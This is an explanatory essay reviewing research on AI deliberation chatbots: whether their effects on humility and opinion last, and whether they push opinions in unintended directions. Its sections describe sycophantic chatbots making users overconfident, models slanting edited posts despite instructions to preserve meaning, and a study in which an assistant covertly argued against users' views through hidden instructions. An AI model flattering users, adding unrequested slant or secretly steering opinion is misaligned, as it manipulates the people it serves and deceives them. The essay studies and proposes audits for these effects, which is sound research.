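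### How many people changed

An average gain of 0.19 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot. To find out, Mahjabin and Baten used the reliable change index, which compares each person's change with the amount of error in the questionnaire:

RCI = (score after − score before) / SE

SE = √2 × SD × √(1 − α)

SD, the spread of people's scores at the start, was 0.763. Cronbach's alpha (α), which measures how consistently people answer the six items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.864. The √2 accounts for error in both scores. These values give an SE of 0.398. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which error alone would produce about 5 percent of the time. This means a score must change by more than 1.96 × 0.398 = 0.78 points in either direction.

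Each score is the average of six whole-number ratings, so it changes in steps of a sixth of a point, and the smallest change that passes is 0.83 points. Joan would pass if she rated five of the six statements one point higher than before.

After the humility dialogue, 14.5 percent of people passed the threshold for reliable improvement, compared with 4.5 percent after the unrelated chat, so about one person in ten improved reliably because of the dialogue. Mahjabin and Baten emphasise that the rate tripled, but 171 of the 200 people who had the dialogue did not reach the threshold. These shares come from the test straight after the conversation, so they don't show how many people were still above the threshold two weeks later.

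The index may miss some real improvement because participants already rated themselves highly. The average starting score was 5.9, where 6 means "agree". Anyone who started above about 6.2 could not have passed even with a perfect final score. If the starting scores roughly followed a bell curve, that was about a third of the participants.

### Learning the answers to the questionnaire

The high starting scores are also a reason to doubt the questionnaire. Most people apparently agree that they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence, but this seems inconsistent with how people typically behave in online comment threads.

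A bigger problem is that the chatbot taught participants the concept that the questionnaire measures. The chatbot's instructions list three ideas to teach: the limits of one's own knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. The questionnaire's six statements cover the same three. Participants spent 12 minutes explaining why these qualities are good, then reported in the survey whether they had them. They could honestly rate themselves higher without behaving any differently.

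Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by citing research showing that its scores correlate with behaviour such as seeking information and are not distorted much by the wish to look good. This defence is reasonable for ordinary use of the scale but less convincing here, because a lesson on humility could raise people's scores without changing their behaviour. The 14-day result doesn't settle whether behaviour changed, since people can remember a lesson for two weeks and seeing the same six statements again would remind them of it.

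Real humility could even lower a person's score. Suppose Joan first strongly agrees that she reconsiders her opinions when she sees new evidence. During the dialogue, she realises that she has never looked at the city's transport budget because she was afraid of what she would find. If she then rates herself a 4, her score falls even though she has become more honest about her limits.

It is also unclear whether the Socratic questions caused the effect. People in the control group learned nothing about humility, so a short article on the subject might have worked as well. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the staged lesson from that of the questions.

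Nobody observed the participants in a later discussion. Mahjabin and Baten point out that behaviour in a discussion is hard to interpret, since a person who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict. This is a good reason not to measure humility by a single behaviour. But online deliberation improves when people answer objections fairly, whatever their reasons.

### Attitudes weeks and months later

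Researchers have tracked changes in attitudes for much longer than changes in humility, usually after conversations in which an AI argued for a position or played a member of a political party. The warmth people gain towards opponents seems to fade quickly. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with an AI that either played a typical Republican or discussed cats and dogs. When 924 of them answered the questions again a week later, most of the added warmth towards Republicans had gone, leaving an effect of about d = 0.15.

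*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same over a longer period. In the study, 1,983 Americans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree, and Kim and colleagues predicted that breaking this pattern would reduce polarization.

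Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Affective polarization initially fell by 5.3 points among people who met an opponent who agreed with them and by 3.1 points among those who met an ally who disagreed, relative to people who met an ally who agreed. Participants' own positions did not detectably change in either case.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them completed a survey that Kim and colleagues presented as an unrelated study. Only one effect was still statistically significant: people who had met a disagreeing ally saw a wider gap between their own position and their party's, by 3.9 points, down from 5.4. The largest change in belief, an 11.3-point reduction in how far away the other party seemed after meeting an agreeing opponent, was no longer significant. The results therefore don't show that beliefs about the parties generally outlast feelings about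 them.

Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change, partly because participants may have given answers that seemed to fit the conversation they had just had. The same caution applies to any experiment without a follow-up.

Changes in people's positions tend to last longer, although they also shrink. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up, with 2,782 people rating their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size.

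*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) seems to be an exception. On an index of movement towards the chatbot's side, people scored 0.087 straight after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. Scores also rose after a neutral conversation, so the difference between the two conversations grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, a rise that small could easily be due to chance.

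### Moderate for a month

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot meant to make people more moderate, which sounds closer to a critical-thinking tool. In December 2024, 811 Americans who favored or opposed more support for Ukraine spent up to six minutes talking to GPT-4o. One version was meant to move them to the middle of a seven-point scale, which represented keeping aid at its current level.

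This chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did. About 33 percent of its users became more moderate, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Walter ran the follow-up an average of 29 days later, under a different researcher's name and with a new layout and unrelated questions, so that participants would not connect it with the chatbot. About 70 percent of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

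The disguise makes this result more convincing than most, since participants had little reason to repeat an answer they thought the researcher wanted. Dropouts are also unlikely to explain it, because the immediate effect was nearly the same among those who came back. The control chatbot is a bigger concern. Walter describes it as neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their views. It barely changed their positions on the day, but the extra confidence may have made them harder to sway during the following month, which could account for part of the lasting difference between the groups.

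The chatbot's method was also far from Socratic, since it was instructed to make clear that it was giving arguments and not asking for opinions. The arguments it was given depended on the person's position. For example, it had the argument that the United States was spending only about 0.35 percent of its GDP on Ukraine for people who wanted less aid, and that the country had already provided about $175 billion for people who wanted more. Someone who moved to the middle after hearing only one of these figures had not necessarily thought about the issue more carefully.

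In a second experiment, on immigration, people who read a plain list of arguments moderated their views about as much as people who talked to the AI, so the arguments may have mattered more than the conversation.

### Eighteen weeks after a four-minute chat

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks. One group replied three times to GPT-3.5's arguments for a legal market in kidneys, while the control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The table compares how far the two groups' attitudes had changed since the start.

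| Time since the conversation | Participants | Advantage of the chatbot (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 632 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

When compared directly, the chatbot's users and the control group did not differ significantly after 7 or 18 weeks. Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted 18 weeks, because the chatbot's users were still more favourable than at the start (4.27 compared with 3.95 on a nine-point scale, p = 0.012), while the control group had not changed significantly. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the groups differ.

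We also can't conclude that the effect had disappeared. Only 85 people remained in the control group at the end, so the comparison probably could not have detected an effect much smaller than d = 0.35. In a second study, with 867 people and the newer GPT-4o, the difference from the control group was no longer significant after one week (d = 0.13).

### Why persuasion is a poor guide

These experiments bear only indirectly on tools that ask questions. People may forget the arguments a persuasive chatbot gives them, or hear someone rebut them. A questioning chatbot instead has people produce their own arguments, which tend to have longer-lasting effects. But a conversation without new information may have a smaller effect to begin with.

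Sheen's control group wrote about their own views, which is close to reflection, and their attitudes did not change significantly at any point. But nobody asked them follow-up questions, and Sheen suggests that future research examine Socratic questioning. The closest direct evidence is Enríquez's one-month follow-up on deliberation.io, which found mixed results for participants' positions.

A lasting change in stance is also a strange goal for a tool that is supposed to make people think. Suppose the chatbot's questions lead Joan to moderate her support for free buses. Two weeks later she reads a study of a city that tried them, finds that the poorest residents gained most, and returns to her original view. Her answer in a follow-up survey would count as evidence that the effect had worn off, even though the tool should encourage people to look for evidence and act on it. Her answer would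 have counted as a success if she had read nothing and kept the moderate view.

A critical-thinking tool should be judged less by whether changes in opinion last, as a persuader would be, than by whether people can still examine an argument without prompting.

### Skill without the tool

The best evidence comes from education. In *Moving Beyond Review*, Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026) had 93 students training as medical assistants in Switzerland write reflections on events at work. For about half, a chatbot asked questions before they wrote and displayed the main points of their answers beside the page. The others typed answers to the same questions into plain text boxes. The chatbot group wrote deeper and better organised reflections. Up to a week later, everyone wrote another reflection without this help, and the chatbot group's advantage was smaller.

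The effect was likely to shrink somewhat because students earned points for covering things the chatbot had asked about, such as what they would do differently next time. Students who had just answered those questions could put their answers straight into their text. The later test is a better measure of what they had learned, but students still had some help because they first reread what they had written the week before, and those who had used the chatbot had a better example to work from.

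Other classroom results conflict. In *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (2026), 90 men learning English in Iran used a Socratic chatbot, an ordinary one or no AI. The Socratic group improved most on tests of critical thinking and argumentation taken before and after the programme. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), 14 students in a university statistics course used an AI set up to question them and made no gains on a standard critical-thinking test. With so few students, only a large gain would have been noticeable.

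Using an AI tool may also leave people worse at reasoning without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading task in which people had an AI's help and then lost it. They solved 76 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 89 percent for people who had never had the AI, and they skipped more of them. That AI helped people solve the problems, whereas a questioning tool leaves the work to the user. But people can also come to depend on being questioned, and someone used to a chatbot asking what their opponents would say may stop considering it on their own.

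### The tenth session

Only repeated use would show whether people learn from a tool, get bored with it or come to depend on it. Zhu and colleagues ran two sessions 14 days apart, which is too few to tell. Kim and colleagues expect that lasting change may require repeated conversations, but their results suggest that people would avoid having them. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot when it played an ally and agreed with them. After any other version, they were less willing to discuss politics again with members of the party the chatbot had represented.

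People who keep using a tool may change how they use it. The students in the statistics course most often used the AI to confirm what they already thought. Someone might have a chatbot ask them hard questions in the first week but use it to check their grammar by the tenth, and a single-session experiment could not detect that change.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

In a convincing experiment, researchers would have people use the tool repeatedly and then observe how they argue without it. For example, a city could recruit residents for eight weekly sessions, each on a different local issue, and randomly assign the residents to four groups.

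| Group | Weekly sessions | What comparing it with the first group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | Eight conversations with a Socratic chatbot | |
| Single questioning | One such conversation, then seven unrelated chats | Whether repetition adds anything |
| Written questions | The same kinds of questions on a plain form | Whether the chatbot's replies matter |
| Unrelated chat | Eight conversations about other subjects | Whether the tool has any effect |

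Participants would discuss an issue with other people straight after the first and last sessions, then again one week and three months later. The later discussions would cover new issues, and participants could not use AI in them. Each participant would talk to two people who disagreed with them and had not used the tool, as on a real forum. As in Walter's experiment, the later invitations should appear to come from an unrelated study.

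Human coders would score the transcripts without knowing which group a participant was in or how much time had passed. They would focus on how well people justified their claims and answered objections. The researchers could test open-mindedness separately by varying the strength of the objections participants face. Discussion partners could say whether they felt heard. The analysis should include people who stopped using the chatbot after three weeks, because a tool that most people abandon doesn't work, even if it helps the rest a lot.

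The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, researchers need about 390 people in each group at the final discussion. If 30 percent drop out, they must start with about 560 per group, or 2,240 across four groups, plus the discussion partners. Even that may be too few, because in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the effect on individuals was only 0.22 immediately after the chatbot conversation. If half of that effect remained after three months, detecting it would take about 1,300 people per group.

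A city could also use the result to decide how to use the chatbot. If people argued better only in discussions straight after a session, the city would have to offer the chatbot before every consultation. If they still argued better three months later, the city could treat the eight sessions as a course and let residents take part in later consultations without the chatbot.

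## Whether the tools push opinions in unintended directions

If a city offers the same chatbot to all its residents, even a slight push in one direction could change the result of a consultation. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training may have slanted the model or a designer may write questions that are harder for one side to answer.

### Four effects that look alike in a survey

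A chatbot can shift average opinion to one side, move people on both sides towards the middle, make people less sure of views they keep, or steer them towards a view chosen by whoever wrote its prompt. These invented numbers show some possible results for six residents who rate free buses from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

| What happens | Each of 3 opponents | Each of 3 supporters | Average opinion | Average distance from the midpoint | Average confidence |
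|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| Drift to one side | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| Movement towards the middle | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Loss of confidence | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 65% |
| Everyone changes sides | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The average changes only when opinion drifts. When everyone changes sides, all six people move by three points, but the average stays at 4. The final answers (three 3s and three 5s) are also the same as when people move towards the middle, so researchers can tell these two cases apart only by comparing each person's first and second answers.

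Steering has no row in the table because the rows list results, and steering is a cause. Someone could write a prompt to produce any of these results, but each could also happen by accident. Identifying steering requires reading the prompt or comparing chatbots with different prompts.

The deliberation.io experiments found that opinions moved towards the middle, and the DeepMind experiment found no difference in direction by the end of the discussion. Neither set of published results shows which way each side moved immediately after using the chatbot.

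### Questions without arguments

A chatbot that only asks questions may still push opinions. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of chatbot in three preregistered experiments. Over six rounds, it asked people open questions about their values and reasons and repeated their statements back in a supportive tone, without adding facts or counterarguments. Other versions encouraged empathy, corrected misconceptions, or had people play a displaced person. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

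The table shows how many percentage points more support for refugees rose in each group than in the control group. The last column comes from a separate British experiment that compared the groups two weeks after the conversation. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Chatbot | Britain (554 people) | Kenya (250) | Britain, two weeks later (521) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 2.9* | 5.5* | 1.0 |
| Empathy | 3.6* | 5.6* | 1.3 |
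| Corrections | 1.1 | 6.9* | 2.2 |
| Role-play | 9.7* | 12.6* | 5.9 |

Questions alone raised support slightly in the first two experiments. They did not significantly change people's views on refugee policy or their impressions of refugees, nor did they significantly outperform a flyer of facts in either country. In the third experiment, the questioning chatbot had no significant effect immediately or two weeks later. The 95 percent confidence interval for the two-week estimate runs from −5.2 to 7.2 points, so a lasting effect as large as the original one is possible.

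The evidence for the immediate rise is also weaker than its reported significance implies, because Bashardoust and colleagues tested only for increases. Two-sided tests with the same correction for multiple comparisons would give a p-value of about 0.09 in each country. A one-sided test is reasonable for researchers who hope to raise support, but a check for unintended influence must be able to detect changes in either direction.

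It isn't obvious why open questions would favour one side. People may tell a supportive listener that they are generous and then give survey answers to match. The British participants also leaned slightly left, so examining their own values may have moved most of them in the same direction. A more conservative group might have moved the other way. The choice of questions could matter too, because the researchers wanted to increase support for refugees and refined their prompts with people who had volunteered to help refugees.

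An author can also use questions to steer people deliberately. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on what schools should teach. One version used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, and gave no new information. The researchers expected it to be the most persuasive of their four methods, but it was often the weakest. It shifted views on schools but had no significant effect on views about immigration. Questions therefore seem to be a weak way to steer people, though they can still change some views.

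### Less confident, on the same side

A conversation with an AI can make people less sure of their position without changing which side they are on. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preregistered experiment, GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people. The researchers instructed it to strengthen each person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, weaken that view, or talk about something other than politics. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their views, and the effect lasted up to 21 days.

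Sevi and Mekik seem to describe the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*. They estimate the drop at about 4 percentage points and report that 1,293 people took part in both waves. If it is the same experiment, about a third of the original participants did not return.

When the AI was instructed to strengthen people's views, there was no evidence that it made them more confident. Sevi and Mekik put this more cautiously, reporting that GPT-4 lowered confidence more reliably than it raised it. It is unclear from the two abstracts whether people in the strengthening condition lost confidence or stayed the same. Part of the asymmetry could come from the scale, since someone who is already 90 percent sure can gain only 10 points but can lose 90. People have also usually heard the arguments for their own side, while an objection may be new to them.

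Other chatbots have strengthened people's views, so the GPT-4 experiment does not show that AI in general can only weaken convictions. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which American voters became more attached to their preferred presidential candidate after six minutes with a bot that supported the same one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that flattering chatbots made users more certain by giving them a one-sided selection of facts, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A tool that only agreed with Joan might therefore entrench her view less than one that gave her three more statistics in favour of free buses.

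Losing confidence can be good or bad, depending on how well founded the confidence was. Suppose Joan is 90 percent sure that free buses would reduce traffic but has read nothing about it, while Omar is 90 percent sure what share of the transport budget comes from fares because he looked it up. A chatbot that makes both 10 points less sure has improved Joan's judgement and damaged Omar's. Researchers could test for this by asking some factual questions and checking whether people lose more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

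AI may not be necessary to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in theories they believed. Users became less convinced, but so did people who reflected without a chatbot.

### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

Any useful conversation will change some people's minds, so a tool should not be expected to leave opinions unchanged. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the opinion changes that chatbots cause with those in Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again.

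Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest covered tax, benefits, voting and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

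For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). This pattern did not appear after the travel conversations, so it seems to come from discussing the topic.

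Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that this should reassure us. People who disagree about taxes will never agree on which way an AI should move opinion on them, but they may agree on what a fair process looks like. A Deliberative Poll gives people new information, contact with people who disagree with them and time to think, and leaves the decision to them. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll, it may be doing so for similarly good reasons. They suggest that developers report this comparison when releasing a model.

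Correlation is a sensible first check, but it can miss a uniform slant. Suppose deliberation changes support for four proposals by −1, 0, +1 and +2 points, and a chatbot changes it by 0, +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is 1, although the chatbot leaves support for every proposal one point higher than deliberation does. A correlation across 65 proposals can also be positive when the chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation on a few. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time, especially where they would benefit the company that makes the model.

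Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). People's answers to the political questions had also become less spread out in the polls, but they became slightly more spread out after people talked to the AI. This increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models told users what they wanted to hear.

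The six models had very similar effects. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging, and it does suggest that no single company's model has an unusual influence. But if all six share a slant from similar training data, comparing them with each other would not reveal it, and a city could not avoid it by switching models.

Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or incomplete information. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance, and not to train models to score well on it. The polls are also an imperfect standard, since someone chooses the briefing materials and another random sample might have shifted differently. I also think agreement between these general-purpose discussion partners and the polls is weak evidence about a Socratic chatbot that only asks questions.

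### Slant in the words a tool suggests

Tools that supply wording can push people's opinions more directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

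A follow-up study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same with autocomplete suggestions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. A warning did reduce the AI's influence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, but there the AI was openly disputing something people believed, which gave them something more obvious to resist than autocomplete does.

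*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. People who write with AI suggestions tend to start by evaluating the suggestion instead of working out what they want to say. They feel in full control because they can always edit the text, and they don't notice the AI's influence. If so, users' sense of control is also poor evidence of whether a critical-thinking tool has influenced their opinions.

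In these experiments the researchers chose the slant, but models can also add one that nobody requested. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits still slanted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. When asked directly, the models spoke favourably of atheism, so a model's stated opinion would not reliably predict the slant of its edits.

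Small edits can add up when people read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In a simplified form:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the posts a person reads

edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

λ is how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion the AI pulls every post towards, and a lower m means a stronger pull. Suppose everyone in Joan's city starts at 0.5 on free buses, λ is 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1 (so m = 0.9 and ν = 1). One edit only moves a post from 0.5 to 0.55. But readers adjust to the edited posts, then write new ones that the AI edits again, and the average opinion settles at about 0.64. The example assumes that the AI edits every post and that readers treat the edited posts as the writers' own views, so the effect on a real forum would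 probably be smaller.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate steering in everyday use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

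Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings. The users it reached changed their opinions only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

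These results are more reassuring for general assistants than for deliberation tools, because people would use a city's chatbot specifically to discuss an issue such as buses, rather than only occasionally bringing it up. In a more comparable test from the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

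Users of the covert version rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on five-point scales. Researchers can detect a difference that small by comparing large groups, but a single user has no ordinary version for comparison. Velez and colleagues recommend that outside auditors regularly give chatbots the same prompts and look for changes in the answers.

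### Is moderation an improvement?

Unlike drift or steering, movement towards the middle is an effect that some people want tools to have. Walter argues that polarization harms democratic institutions and economic stability. On this view it resembles pollution, because the harm falls on everybody and no individual has much reason to reduce it. *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), a preprint on experiments with blunt and listening chatbots, also treats polarization as a threat to individuals and societies.

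Being in the middle of a scale doesn't make an opinion right. In 1910, a compromise bill in Britain would have given the vote only to some women with property. A chatbot that moved suffragettes and their opponents towards that bill would have reduced polarization, but it would also have moved the suffragettes away from the correct view.

Moderating people's opinions can also favour one side when the sides are unequal. Suppose eight residents rate free buses 6 out of 7 and two rate them 2, for an average of 5.2. If the chatbot moves everyone one point towards the middle, the average falls to 4.6 because most residents started as supporters. A yes-or-no vote would still come out eight to two, so the effect on a real decision depends on how the city counts opinions.

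Moderating people's opinions does not reliably produce the goodwill that defenders of moderation want. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, people's positions moved closer to their opponents', but people did not become more willing to see their opponents as reasonable on immigration. They did on schools, but only after interactive conversations, in which the AI often argued for tolerance.

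A more fundamental objection is that disagreement is part of democracy, not a fault in individual citizens. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that democracy needs open conflict between opponents who accept each other's legitimacy, and that an apparent consensus often hides who has lost. Theorists with similar concerns would rather connect deliberation to parties, trade unions and social movements than use technology to bring individuals closer together. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticises the Habermas Machine for narrowing what counts as political and giving people a secondary role.

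This criticism fits the Habermas Machine better than a questioning tool, because the machine writes statements for people to agree on, while a questioning tool can leave their disagreements intact for the discussion. But it does apply to a tool whose makers count more moderate opinions as success. If Joan's neighbours want free buses because they can't afford the fare, they still can't afford it after a chatbot makes their demands milder.

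Moderation can still result from good deliberation. The partisan gap narrowed in the Deliberative Polls after people heard from experts and each other, though nobody had told them to compromise. Researchers therefore have good reason to measure moderation, but this doesn't justify designing a chatbot to produce it.

### What a tool's makers could publish

The simplest thing to publish is the prompt, along with the name and version of the model. X published the instructions for a feature in which its chatbot, Grok, explains posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok with those instructions on posts about abortion and found that it supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights. Because they had the instructions, they could trace the difference to one guideline.

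A fair prompt is not enough, however, because the models that tilted people's posts were instructed to preserve the posts' meaning. Makers of a questioning tool could also publish samples of the questions it generates for each side, so that outsiders can judge whether the questions are equally difficult.

Researchers could report how opinion moved on each issue, since a push of 0.3 points to the left on housing and 0.3 to the right on policing could cancel out in an average over all issues. For each issue, they would give the change in opinion among people who started on each side, along with any change in confidence. They should measure both right after people use the chatbot, before a discussion can mask its effect, and compare the changes with those among people who answered the same questions on a plain form.

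Ruling out a push large enough to matter, which the DeepMind experiment did not do, takes an equivalence test. If the margin, δ, is the largest push researchers would accept, the tool passes on an issue when the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its effect lies between −δ and +δ:

−δ < effect − 1.645 × SE and effect + 1.645 × SE < δ

SE is the standard error of the effect. This test can give a different result from an ordinary significance test. The covert persuasion experiment found a statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, but it would pass with a margin of 0.1 because the 90 percent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064. The questioning chatbot in the refugee study had no significant effect after two weeks, but it would fail with a margin of 2 percentage points because its interval runs from about −4 to 6.

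If the tool has no effect, a study needs about 17 × (SD / δ)² people per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. Here SD is the standard deviation of individual changes in opinion, and δ is the margin. With a standard deviation of 1 point on a seven-point scale and a margin of 0.2, each issue requires about 430 people per group. A margin of 0.1 requires about 1,700.

The makers should set the margin before they see the results and base it on how close the decision is likely to be. A push of one percentage point could decide a consultation that splits 50 to 50, but not one that splits 80 to 20.
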